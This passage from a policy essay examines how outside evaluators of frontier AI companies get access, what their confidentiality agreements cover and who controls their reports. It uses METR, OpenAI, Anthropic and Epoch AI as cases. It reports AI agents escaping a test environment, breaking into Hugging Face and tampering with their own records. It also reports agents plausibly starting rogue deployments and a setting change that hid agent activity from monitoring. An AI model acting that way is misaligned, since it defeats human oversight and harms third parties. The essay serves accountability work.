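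Members can learn a lot when managers do talk to them, as the same programme later showed. At a public meeting in February 2020, the Panel revealed that Boeing's Starliner capsule had suffered a second serious software fault on its first test flight, two months earlier. Neither NASA nor Boeing had announced it. The fault could have made a discarded section of the spacecraft hit the crew capsule, but engineers corrected it while Starliner was still in orbit.

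Even with good access, the Panel mostly hears about evidence instead of examining it, so it could not settle its dispute with Elon Musk over the lunar lander's fuel launches.

Few AI evaluators are as protected as the Panel was when it complained in 2014. NASA might have retaliated by telling it even less, but the Panel would have continued to exist and could have told Congress about the retaliation in its next annual report.

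### How much AI evaluators get to see

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) divides an evaluator's evidence into infrastructure (the models, and the systems that run and monitor them), personnel and documents. Each can expose mistakes that don't show up in the others. A document records what a safeguard should do, a test of the running system shows what it does, and the engineer who maintains it may know of a weakness that nobody has written down. An evaluator who gets only documents has nothing else to check the company's account against.

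METR has worked at nearly every level of access, often with the same developer. When it reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, the company shared some internal documents, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic directly testing part of its internal monitoring and found weaknesses that the company had not known about. METR thought one of them would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure, which suggests that METR would probably have missed it with only documents and interviews.

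Access can also vary from one review to the next. METR reviewed two sections of the new risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026, with very different access each time. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out sixteen days later, Anthropic had supplied extensive other data that it had not made public. METR agreed that the July models had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

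A team with only the report can check whether its argument is consistent, but can't easily detect a false premise without other data. The two sections covered different risks, so the better-informed team might have disagreed with Anthropic even without the extra information. But only that team could check Anthropic's claim against something other than Anthropic's own summary.

### Four developers in one month

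METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their internal models and answered a detailed questionnaire from METR. METR then prepared a private report for each company. The companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

METR investigated whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that keeps running without any human's knowledge or permission. It examined the agents' means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that agents at the time could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but couldn't have made them hard to shut down.

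The evidence for the three parts was uneven. METR could test for itself what the models could do and read their reasoning for signs of bad intent. Whether an attempt would succeed depended on the companies' safeguards, and for those METR relied much more on what the companies told it. The three-week exercise at Anthropic gave it direct evidence about that company's monitoring, but it had no equivalent evidence from the other three. An honest answer to a questionnaire can also be wrong, because the person filling it in may not know of a gap.

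The report assessed companies rather than particular models, so its timing did not depend on a model release. METR planned to repeat the assessment late in 2026.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI agreed to let METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, investigate the models' behaviour.

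The investigators had planned to spend two days on site but spent six. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators had to ask how OpenAI had put together the data they were analysing, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts. OpenAI agreed to two extra visits so the investigators could address problems in earlier versions of their report. If the agreement had strictly fixed the length of the work in advance, they would have had to stop with those problems unsolved.

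The reviewers had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and 1.2 million message-board entries. To read all of it on site, they would have needed to cover more than 200 transcripts and 200,000 entries a day. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost roughly $400,000 in model use. The company had given them more material than a small team could read, so they were short of people and time as well as access. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, later said that embedded evaluators' expertise and the repeatability of their tests also matter, EconoTimes reported.

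The investigators were not allowed to query the model involved or look directly at data from OpenAI's infrastructure. The first restriction was serious because a transcript only records what a model did once. An investigator who can run the model can put it in a similar situation, change one detail and see whether it behaves the same way, which is how researchers normally test an explanation of a model's motives. METR and Redwood Research concluded that one of the main motives was a drive to understand how the system that scored the models worked, but they had to base this on what the agents had written and done and could not confirm it with an experiment.

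The investigators estimated that about 10 per cent of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, because computing environments had reset or runs had ended early. Agents had also tampered with the records in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts reviewed. A right of access can't recover missing logs, so an agreement should also require the developer to preserve the records and the exact version of the model after any serious incident. If the developer doesn't keep that version, it can't fulfil a later promise to let investigators query it.

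Charnock and colleagues argue that an investigation would start faster if evaluators were already working inside the company, because the contracts would be in place and the team would know the systems. This seems right, although the team might then have to investigate a failure it had overlooked.

### The September pledges

Gyges quotes Amodei's pledge to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei called on every leading AI company to do this and committed Anthropic to it whatever the others did.

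Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, followed on 12 September. He also used the phrase "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Musk, who runs xAI, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, supported the idea in general terms. Anthropic and other companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. By Anthropic's account, the signatories pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. That promise is much easier to keep, because a company could meet it by sending an evaluator a finished model.

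Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving six METR employees this kind of access. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes the company as saying that the METR employees' access to internal tools and systems roughly matches that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also said it encouraged its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on risk.

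Judging by the published terms, Anthropic took about a month to do most of what Amodei had promised. At present, only the two organisations can judge whether METR's people learn as much as Anthropic's own risk staff. The arrangement is also weaker than the bank supervision that Amodei cited as a precedent, because bank examiners have a legal right to be inside banks. Gyges, writing a month before the arrangement began, objected that METR would have no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't revoke. A public promise from the chief executive makes revoking that authority more embarrassing, but it doesn't give METR a right to stay.

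### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI took longer. By 22 September it had published four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). It announced assessors on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four of them and sets out protocols for matters such as scope, disputes and conversations with employees.

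| Assessor | Subject | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, versions saved during training, training data, flagged behaviour and some researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The models' internal workings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Samples of saved versions, training records and monitoring records |
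| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and written safety arguments |

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, calls the four organisations good picks and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this. He also argues that the programme plainly fails to meet Altman's pledge of 12 September. OpenAI presented it as honouring the White House accord, which he thinks may well be true, but did not mention the pledge. To him this looks like a retreat from the stronger promise to the weaker one, though he hopes the pilot will lead to the full version.

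One of the four assessors, Transluce, agrees with him about the access. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the access in a six-week pilot, starting in early December, as "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Transluce has good reason to want its access to look impressive, so its denial is strong evidence.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Apollo Research can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Under these rules, an employee worried about safety might reasonably keep the concern to herself.

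OpenAI describes assessors' access as deep. It says they get some of the same internal resources as its researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. It told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

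The two descriptions are compatible, because an assessor can have deep access to one training run and no view of the company around it. That may suit a narrow question such as METR's, and METR can set its own priorities within the run. OpenAI selected the run, but it is the company's largest so far, so it is hard to accuse OpenAI of picking a harmless one. The narrow terms are less suited to finding problems that nobody thought to include in the scope, and finding such problems is much of the reason for placing assessors on site.

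Goodfire's findings, by contrast, are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may be useful, but it shouldn't count as a check on OpenAI's conclusions.

So Altman had not kept his pledge by the end of November. OpenAI calls this a first phase, and Transluce expects a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, though the details are not final. If the second phase still depends on approved lists of employees and records chosen by the company, Mowshowitz's reading will be hard to dispute.

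### Why unpaid evaluators still hold back

METR admitted that its need for good relations with companies affected the Frontier Risk Report, including some decisions about what to leave out. This is still the best direct evidence of how fear of losing access influences reviewers. The largest concession, which was part of the design, let any company withdraw silently, for any reason, until that company had approved non-public information for the report. METR prepared the private reports before the companies gave that approval, so a company could read METR's assessment of it and then leave. Readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined the four named ones and then dropped out.

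A company's option to leave can influence an evaluator even if no company uses it. Suppose METR had drafted a paragraph that would probably make one company leave. Keeping the paragraph would risk losing that company's evidence, and the public might never see the paragraph anyway, while softening it would keep the company involved and preserve most of the finding. A sensible person could soften it without feeling dishonest.

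METR stands by its conclusions, but says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability and that future assessments need clearer standards for what companies must disclose. Its confidence is plausible, because the omissions it describes are mostly peripheral and the conclusion that agents could plausibly have gone rogue inside four leading companies reflects poorly on all of them. But the people who felt the pressure also judged how much difference it made, and no second team saw the same evidence.

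METR takes no money from these companies, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The pressure remains because an evaluator can replace money but not access. An evaluator with ten equal donors loses 10 per cent of its income if one leaves, and it can look for another. If a developer shuts it out, it loses all its inside evidence about that developer, and nobody else can supply it.

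The fear of losing access also differs from the hope of another contract, which a rich evaluator could ignore. It affects people who care only about safety, perhaps more than it affects people who care about money. They may think it is worth softening one sentence to get another year of evidence, and sometimes they will be right. But the same argument will be available next year, when the evaluator knows the company better and has even more to lose.

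Developers also have something to lose by cutting off an evaluator's access. In October 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could exceed $2 trillion, and devoted much of its investor presentation to its safety measures, according to IT之家. Removing METR that month could have hurt the sale. Three weeks after the arrangement became public, METR published its disagreement with Anthropic over the early warning threshold, while its staff were still working inside the company. This shows that an evaluator with extensive access can contradict its host. But doing so was easier than it would be at most times, because the arrangement was under close public scrutiny and Anthropic had only just made its promise.

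The prospect of an evaluator leaving puts pressure on a developer only if outsiders would notice the departure. Leaving silently therefore weakens the evaluator's position, because the company avoids both a bad report and the embarrassment of a public exit.

### Agreeing access in advance

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators and developers settle rights of access before an assessment begins. An evaluator with a contractual right doesn't have to ask for each document as a favour, so it has less reason to limit its requests. The developer also benefits because it can plan for security and staff time.

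An access agreement that lists specific items will go out of date quickly. Neither METR nor Redwood Research could have known before arriving at OpenAI that they would need more transcripts. A right to test a named model becomes useless when the developer replaces that model a month later. Broader wording holds up better, such as a right to examine whichever model is currently the most capable in internal use, and to see any record the company relied on to declare it safe.

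The agreement also needs to state how long access lasts. Charnock and colleagues think rapid progress in AI already justifies continuous assessment, with flexible periods as a fallback. A continuous presence lets evaluators see ordinary working days, whereas a company that knows the date of a visit can prepare what they see. Random, unannounced visits, which food inspectors use, would also help, but a developer may need time to vet people and set up secure devices. Evaluators who are already in place can make spot checks without that delay.

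The contract is hard to enforce. An evaluator that sues a developer for withholding records will probably recover very little before the records stop mattering, and the lawsuit will end their relationship. For now, the evaluator's practical remedy is to tell the public that the developer broke the agreement, so the agreement has to allow that. A law requiring access would give the evaluator a stronger remedy.

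### The same access as employees

Charnock and colleagues propose giving outside evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. This avoids the need to list everything evaluators may see. When the developer builds a new tool or starts a new training run, its own risk staff will need to see it, so the evaluators will automatically gain the right to see it too.

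Matching outside evaluators' access to an employee's can fail if the wrong employee is chosen. If a company withholds information from its risk team, evaluators with the same access as that team won't see it either. A developer could even narrow the team's permissions in order to narrow the evaluators'. Using a senior researcher as the benchmark makes this harder, because the company needs her to be well informed.

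Outside evaluators with the same permissions as employees may still know less than they do. Employees also learn from meetings, messages and informal conversations, and they may say less or switch channels when an outsider joins. An evaluator can check its access by taking ten factual claims from the developer's latest internal risk assessment and seeing whether its own staff can open the evidence behind each one. If they can open it for only six, the evaluator doesn't have parity with employees, even if the developer has announced that it does.

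Developers have reason to be cautious about giving reviewers access. Embedded evaluators will overhear things outside their scope, and a messaging system such as Slack mixes safety discussions with personal matters and business strategy. Documents a company gives a reviewer can also end up in court, as Capital One found when a judge ordered it to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach. Attackers can also target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

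These risks are a stronger argument for tight security than for narrow access. An evaluator who works on a company laptop in a company office, with her activity logged, is less likely to leak secrets than one who receives files over the internet. European Central Bank inspectors work this way at the banks they visit, in lockable rooms with read-only access to records. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who must wait before joining a competitor could in some respects pose less risk than an employee, who may be free to join one immediately. On Slack, a developer could give evaluators access only to the channels where staff discuss safety.

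### Refusals, delays and published lists

No developer will grant every request, so the agreement should discourage refusals by requiring developers to explain them. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators get any additional information they ask for unless the developer has a specific reason to deny it, which the developer must tell them. Knowing the reason lets an evaluator negotiate. If the developer withholds a file because it contains a customer's medical records, for example, she can ask for it with the names removed.

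Transluce has a weaker right to information at OpenAI but a stronger right to disclose how OpenAI handles its requests. It can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. If they disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. It can also take concerns directly to the committee. The committee's members are further removed from the research staff than an ordinary manager, but they are still part of OpenAI's governance.

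A developer can also deny access by delaying. In a six-week pilot, an evaluator who receives a record after three weeks has only half the pilot left to study it, and a request still "under consideration" in week six has in effect been refused. The published list should therefore give the dates of each request and its answer.

These lists have two weaknesses. Evaluators can't request a document they don't know exists, which is one reason conversations with staff matter so much. And an evaluator that wants to stay on good terms with a developer may ask for less, so twenty requests granted out of twenty could reflect the evaluator's timidity rather than the company's openness. A standard set of requests, written by an outside group such as the AI Evaluator Forum and used at every developer, would help with this. No evaluator would seem hostile for making them, and readers could compare the companies'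 answers.

Readers also need to know whether the developer withheld evidence from the evaluator or only from readers. For its November assessment of Anthropic, METR published a table of the important evidence it had considered, showing what it could and could not discuss. Apollo Research has secured the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI, and its reports will include the questions it could not assess. Such questions weaken a conclusion more than evidence the evaluator saw but could not discuss, because nobody independent has examined them. The number of items on either list is a poor guide to how much is missing, since one missing record about the most capable model can matter more than nineteen that the developer supplied.

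### More than one evaluator

Using several evaluators can solve both problems only if they look at the same things. Then more people see each piece of evidence, and no single relationship matters as much. OpenAI's four assessors have largely separate subjects, so if Transluce misses or omits a flaw in OpenAI's alignment tests, METR may never come across it while studying a training run.

Giving two evaluators access to the same evidence would make an unflattering finding less likely to go unreported. Suppose each has a 30 per cent chance of leaving out a particular finding. If they publish separately and decide independently, the chance that both leave it out is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. The real figure would be higher, because both would worry about how the same company might react. But each would also know that the other might publish the finding, and an evaluator that had left it out would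 then have to explain why.

Having several evaluators also makes each one easier to replace. A developer that dismissed its only embedded team would have to explain why it had none, while a developer with four teams could drop the strictest and still point to the other three. The agreement could reduce this advantage by requiring the developer to give any replacement the same access as the team that left, along with that team's unfinished requests.

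## Writing the confidentiality agreement

A broad nondisclosure agreement, signed in exchange for access, can stop an evaluator from telling anyone what it found, even if it saw everything it asked for. Few developers would open their systems without a nondisclosure agreement, and they have good reasons. The agreement has to protect the developer's legitimate secrets without preventing criticism of the developer.

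### What secrecy is for

Four kinds of information deserve protection, for different lengths of time. Security flaws should stay confidential until someone fixes them. For example, Charnock and colleagues recount that METR's evaluator, during three weeks at Anthropic, found that changing a single setting relabelled an AI agent's activity so that the monitoring skipped it. Anyone who read about this flaw before Anthropic fixed it could have used it to evade the monitoring, but afterwards other developers could learn from it.

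Trade secrets, such as training methods, can stay valuable for years. Personal data, such as a customer's conversations with a chatbot, belongs to someone who never signed the agreement, so neither side can waive its protection.

Dangerous technical detail, such as a step that would help someone make a pathogen, may never be safe to publish. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, decides what to withhold by comparing its findings with a set of material that models should refuse to provide, by consulting academics, civil society groups and governments, or both. This keeps the decision away from the developer, which might otherwise claim that an embarrassing result was too dangerous to publish.

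An unflattering finding fits none of these categories. An evaluator can report that a safeguard failed in 30 of 100 attempts without describing any of the attempts.

### The Panel's open files and closed visits

Congress wrote most of the Panel's confidentiality terms. The United States Code's *Advisory committee procedures* (2022) requires a federal advisory committee to announce its meetings, hold them in public and keep detailed minutes. The public can also inspect documents the committee writes or receives, including drafts and working papers, subject to the Freedom of Information Act.

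That act exempts trade secrets, confidential business information, some personal information and classified material, among other things. An agency that refuses a request has to cite an exemption, and the requester can challenge the refusal in court. A challenge can take years, but it allows someone outside the agency to overrule the refusal.

The Administrator can close part of a meeting only for reasons listed in federal law, and must state the reasons in writing. A committee that holds closed sessions must also publish a summary of its activities at least once a year.

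The Panel does much of its work out of public view without any such order. NASA's charter for the Panel allows members to meet separately for fact-finding and preparation, and NASA says the 2025 annual report drew partly on these sessions. Federal regulations have long exempted meetings held before a public one "solely to gather information, conduct research, or analyze relevant issues and facts," according to the text on FindLaw. The General Services Administration's *Aligning the Federal Management Regulation (FMR) With the Administration's Deregulatory Priorities* (2025) revised those regulations and removed parts that no statute required, so anyone planning closed visits should check the current text.

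The exemption is sensible, because an engineer at a contractor's factory will probably speak more freely without reporters in the room. But members who analyse the facts together in private can easily reach their conclusions there too, and the minutes of the public meeting wouldn't show it. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* notes that critics have also questioned how members' emails fit the exemption.

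Neither the charter nor the law on advisory committees has a special rule for contractors' proprietary data. The protection comes from the freedom of information exemption and from the criminal law against government employees leaking trade secrets. The Panel was still able to reveal Starliner's second software fault in 2020.

The Panel works in the open by default and the agency has to justify each secret, whereas most AI nondisclosure agreements require evaluators to get permission before they speak. AI evaluators can't adopt all of the Panel's rules, because a developer could reasonably refuse to give its training records to a committee whose files are open to requests. But they can adopt the requirement that whoever wants something kept secret must give a reason that an outsider can test.

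### Six clauses, each written two ways

The wordings in this table are invented. A lawyer would need to adapt them, but they show how similar clauses can have very different effects.

| Clause | Wording that protects information | Wording that silences the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| What is confidential | Trade secrets, unfixed security flaws, personal data and dangerous technical detail | All information from the engagement, including the evaluator's findings |
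| Existence of the agreement | Either side may disclose the engagement, its funding and these terms once the model is public | The evaluator shall not reveal that this agreement exists |
| Duration | Each duty ends when its reason ends, and after two years at most for ordinary business information | All duties continue indefinitely |
| Notes | The evaluator owns its notes, and the developer's files stay on site | The developer owns all notes and may order the evaluator to destroy them |
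| Court orders | The evaluator may disclose what the law requires, after warning the developer where the law allows | The evaluator shall resist every order and disclose nothing without consent |
| Regulators and whistleblowing | Any person may report suspected lawbreaking or serious danger to a competent authority without telling the developer | The evaluator shall raise concerns only with the developer |

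In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers, so such wordings can be compared with real ones. The company called the excerpts illustrative, and they appear to come from more than one template, so a given tester may not have signed all of them.

One excerpt defines as confidential almost any information about OpenAI that a tester gets through the work, the tester's own work product, and the terms of the agreement. Companies often define information about themselves this broadly. Including the work product does more damage, because it makes a tester's findings OpenAI's confidential information as soon as the tester reaches them. The tester may use confidential information only to perform services for OpenAI. Read literally, this would stop a tester who learned at OpenAI how to expose a deceptive model from using that knowledge at Anthropic. Another excerpt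 allows the tester to publish non-commercial research, but only with OpenAI's written approval.

That second excerpt also covers results from any model that the public can't yet use, and it counts each version of a model separately. If OpenAI changed a model between the test and the launch, as it did with GPT-4, the tester's results from the early version could stay confidential even after the final one was on sale. A fairer clause would lift confidentiality from the results on an early version once OpenAI launched the model that came from it.

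If the terms are secret, an evaluator can't tell readers how little it is allowed to say. OpenAI loosened this restriction by publishing the excerpts, because information that becomes public through no fault of the tester is no longer confidential. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI could not redact the agreed description of the work's scope and terms when METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident. There is still a good reason to keep a test secret until launch, because competitors who learn that an evaluator has a new model can infer that a release is near.

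The excerpts differ on how long secrecy lasts. One has no time limit, while another ends the duty two years after each disclosure, except for trade secrets. Two years is a long time when developers replace their best models every few months, and the exception may cover much of what an evaluator would want to discuss. A short deadline works better for security flaws. Software researchers commonly give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, so the company has a reason to hurry.

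### Notes, subpoenas and warnings

OpenAI apparently owns what the tester produces under some of its contracts, since one excerpt has OpenAI license the work back to the tester. Charnock and colleagues discuss ways to handle evaluators' notes, such as limiting copies taken off site or placing notes in escrow, and warn that too much control by the developer could undermine an assessment. Evaluators' notes also record which employees criticised the company. Even if an evaluator owns the notes, the company could still identify those employees if the notes were typed on a company laptop that it can read. The agreement should therefore give evaluators somewhere private to keep the names of people who spoke in confidence.

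OpenAI's wording on court orders is reasonable. A tester may disclose what a law or court requires if it tries to limit the disclosure and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. But this covers only compelled disclosure. If an official phones to ask what an evaluator saw, an evaluator with no other exception would have to stay silent until a subpoena arrived.

The published excerpts contain no exception for voluntary reports to regulators or for whistleblowing. The full contracts may have one, and some laws protect certain disclosures regardless of the contract. But those laws mostly concern lawbreaking, and much of what AI evaluators look for is legal. For example, a company may break no law by using a model that can evade its monitoring. Charnock and colleagues suggest that agreements preserve existing whistleblowing rights. An agreement that did only this would leave out many of the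 most serious dangers, so the exception should also cover serious risks to the public.

The exception should also cover the evaluator's individual employees, because an evaluator that fears losing access might tell its staff to keep quiet. OpenAI's security rules for suppliers require a supplier's staff to accept confidentiality duties that match the supplier's own. If an evaluator's staff sign personal confidentiality agreements, the exception has to appear in those too.

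Developers can fairly object that a mistaken or malicious evaluator could use a broad exception to spread trade secrets. Limiting reports to named authorities that must keep business information confidential meets most of that objection. Requiring advance notice to the developer would also meet it, but would let the developer identify and blame the evaluator who made the report.

### METR's codenames

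Evaluators also restrict access to information among their own staff. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels, from public to siloed within the organisation, and puts the level in the names of documents and chat channels. The levels apply to information about METR's funding, policy work and relationships with developers as well as about models. For an unreleased model, only the researchers directly involved may know its abilities, the testing dates and which company made it. They refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows what it is. They also keep a secret copy of the testing code for each evaluation.

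New staff practise answering awkward questions in live mock interviews, and METR logs slips and near misses. METR's list of easy mistakes includes revealing calendar entries on the displays outside meeting rooms, and betting in public prediction markets on matters where staff may have inside knowledge. Another is telling someone that METR does *not* have access to a model. If METR denied having access to every model except one, a listener could work out which one it was testing.

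These precautions give developers good reason to trust METR with secrets, but they have drawbacks for everyone else. METR asks its staff to base any comment about a developer on public information. It also asks them to avoid sweeping statements outside official communications, such as that no company has anything close to a certain ability. These rules make sense because listeners know that METR has seen unreleased models. But some of the people best able to correct a company's exaggerations may have to leave them uncorrected.

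The silos also leave fewer colleagues to check a finding. If only three people may read a model's answers, nobody else at METR can notice if all three misread them. METR could reduce this risk by clearing one senior colleague outside each team to read the raw material before publication.

### FrontierMath's secret sponsor

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems that it kept unpublished. Leading models solved fewer than 2 per cent of them. On 20 December OpenAI said its new model, o3, had scored about 25 per cent. The same day, Epoch AI updated its paper to thank OpenAI for supporting the benchmark. It had never mentioned this support publicly before.

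A contractor on the project complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's funding. They had signed nondisclosure agreements and did not use email or shared online editors, to keep the problems from leaking. Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised.

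Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. For those 50, OpenAI would receive only the problems. Epoch AI needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. Epoch AI asked before the November announcement, but OpenAI gave permission only ahead of the o3 launch.

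The mathematicians had therefore carefully kept their work secret without knowing that an AI company already owned it. People who read about o3's score before the arrangement became public did not know that OpenAI held most of the answers to the test. None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. Besiroglu said the two organisations had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems, and OpenAI denied using them to guide o3's development. But as commenters on the post pointed out, a company can benefit from a test without training on it if it scores many versions of a model and continues with the best. A verbal promise not to train on the problems does not rule that out, and would be hard to enforce anyway.

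The contract explains only part of the secrecy. Besiroglu first wrote that it had barred Epoch AI from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access to the problems. Epoch AI later said it had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. It had told some of them, without naming the company. Both accounts can be true if the contract barred Epoch AI from naming OpenAI but not from saying that the money came from industry. In that case, Epoch AI could have told every contributor about the industry funding but didn't. Besiroglu conceded that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to say more.

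Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to their work before they took part, to publish such arrangements without being asked, and to contact existing contributors individually. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer was unimpressed by the 50-problem set because OpenAI would still own and see the questions. His objection was reasonable, since a company with the questions could pay mathematicians to answer them.

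Epoch AI has kept the public part of the promise for this benchmark. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page states that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, and links to a conflict-of-interest statement. Only the contributors to later projects can confirm that Epoch AI told them in time. Epoch AI also lists donations it has received of $70,000 or more, but a list of donors may leave out a company that commissions work.

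In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems, or 42 per cent, because of errors. Secrecy may have delayed the discovery of the errors, since few outsiders could check the problems. Twelve of the remaining 338 are now public.

The case also shows that an evaluator needs its own secrets. SecureBio doesn't give developers the answers to its private tests, and forbids them to train on any part of its evaluations. It also withholds some tasks from all outside organisations, and compares models' scores on these with their scores on the rest. If a model scores much higher on the tasks it could have been exposed to, the test has probably leaked. A nondisclosure agreement that binds only the evaluator includes none of these protections.

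### Safe harbours for testers

Evaluators try to get past monitoring, break out of restricted environments and make models produce forbidden material, which would look like an attack if a stranger did it. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the agreement include a safe harbour, which is a developer's promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing within an agreed scope. They note that the US government's cybersecurity agency advises organisations to make similar promises to people who look for flaws in their systems. Some researchers also want companies to promise not to suspend testers' accounts, which matters most to academics who test public models without a contract.

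A safe harbour binds only the company that grants it. If a tester's AI agent breaks into another company's servers, as OpenAI's own models did at Hugging Face, that company can still sue. OpenAI's reward programme for reporting safety flaws requires people who test a model's connections to outside tools to follow the tool providers' terms. Prosecutors aren't bound by a safe harbour either. The developer's consent can make it lawful to probe the developer's own computers, but not to generate sexual images of children, even to check whether a model's safeguards would prevent it.

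Defining the scope is harder. If the agreement lists the permitted tests, an evaluator who follows an unexpected clue beyond the list loses protection when the work is most useful. The agreement could instead protect any testing that a competent tester would reasonably have thought was in scope, and name someone at the developer who must answer questions about scope within a day. It should also protect the evaluator when it reports its findings by the agreed route. Otherwise the developer could still sue over the report after promising not to sue over the test.

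### Recognising an agreement that is too broad

Outsiders rarely see the agreement, but several things suggest that it covers more than legitimate secrets:

- The evaluator won't say who funded the work, even after the model is public.
- The developer quotes the evaluator's results, while the evaluator refers every question about them to the developer.
- The evaluator can't describe the terms it works under, or say whether it may describe them.
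- Results about a model remain unpublished long after the developer has withdrawn it.
- The evaluator can't confirm that its staff may speak to a regulator without asking the developer first.

The last of these is the best one to ask about, because an honest answer reveals no technical information. An evaluator may decline to answer merely out of caution, but it has no security reason to decline.

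A commenter on the FrontierMath post suggested asking Epoch AI direct questions, such as whether it had any undisclosed funders, and accepting "yes", "no" or "can't reply" as answers. Journalists and funders could ask every evaluator the same questions once a year. An evaluator that answered "no" last year and "can't reply" this year has probably signed a confidentiality agreement since. METR's rule against confirming that it lacks access would rightly keep this method from working for questions about unreleased models. But the rule is no reason to refuse questions about money or about the right to warn a regulator.

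## Agreeing who controls the published report

Even under a fair nondisclosure agreement, an evaluator usually has to show the developer its report before publication. This review can catch factual mistakes and stop secrets from leaking. Depending on the terms, it can also let the developer soften or suppress the findings.

### Five rights over a draft

Suppose an evaluator writes in a draft report, "The monitoring system missed 30 of 100 attempts at sabotage, mostly when the agent split its work between two accounts." The developer might have any of five rights over this sentence, listed from weakest to strongest.

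| Developer's right | What it could do to the sentence | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Correct facts | Show that the true count was 28 | The evaluator |
| Request cuts | Ask the evaluator to leave out the two accounts | The evaluator |
| Require cuts in named categories | Remove the two accounts as an unfixed security flaw, but leave the count | The developer, inside those categories only |
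| Approve the text | Refuse to sign off until the sentence reads "The monitoring system caught most attempts" | The developer, in effect |
| Block the report | Stop the sentence and everything around it from appearing | The developer |

The first two rights do little harm, and the right to correct facts improves reports. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, sends an agency its draft and usually allows up to 30 days for comments. It prints the agency's reply in the final report, but the agency can't remove findings it disputes.

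How much a developer can cut from a report depends on the categories of information it has the right to remove. "Unfixed security flaws" covers a few sentences in a typical report, but "non-public information" covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns, so the developer can remove almost all the evidence and leave only the conclusion.

The two strongest rights, approving the text and blocking publication, overlap. A developer with approval rights can block the report by rejecting every version, and one with blocking rights can bargain over the wording by threatening to use them. Bargaining may mislead readers more than blocking does, because they see a report that looks complete and can't tell what the evaluator first wrote.

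Even a right to correct facts can work like a right to block publication if it has no deadline. A developer that spends four months checking a draft may have replaced the model by the time it finishes. The agreement could give the developer ten working days to comment, after which the evaluator may publish.

### NASA can't hold back the Panel's report

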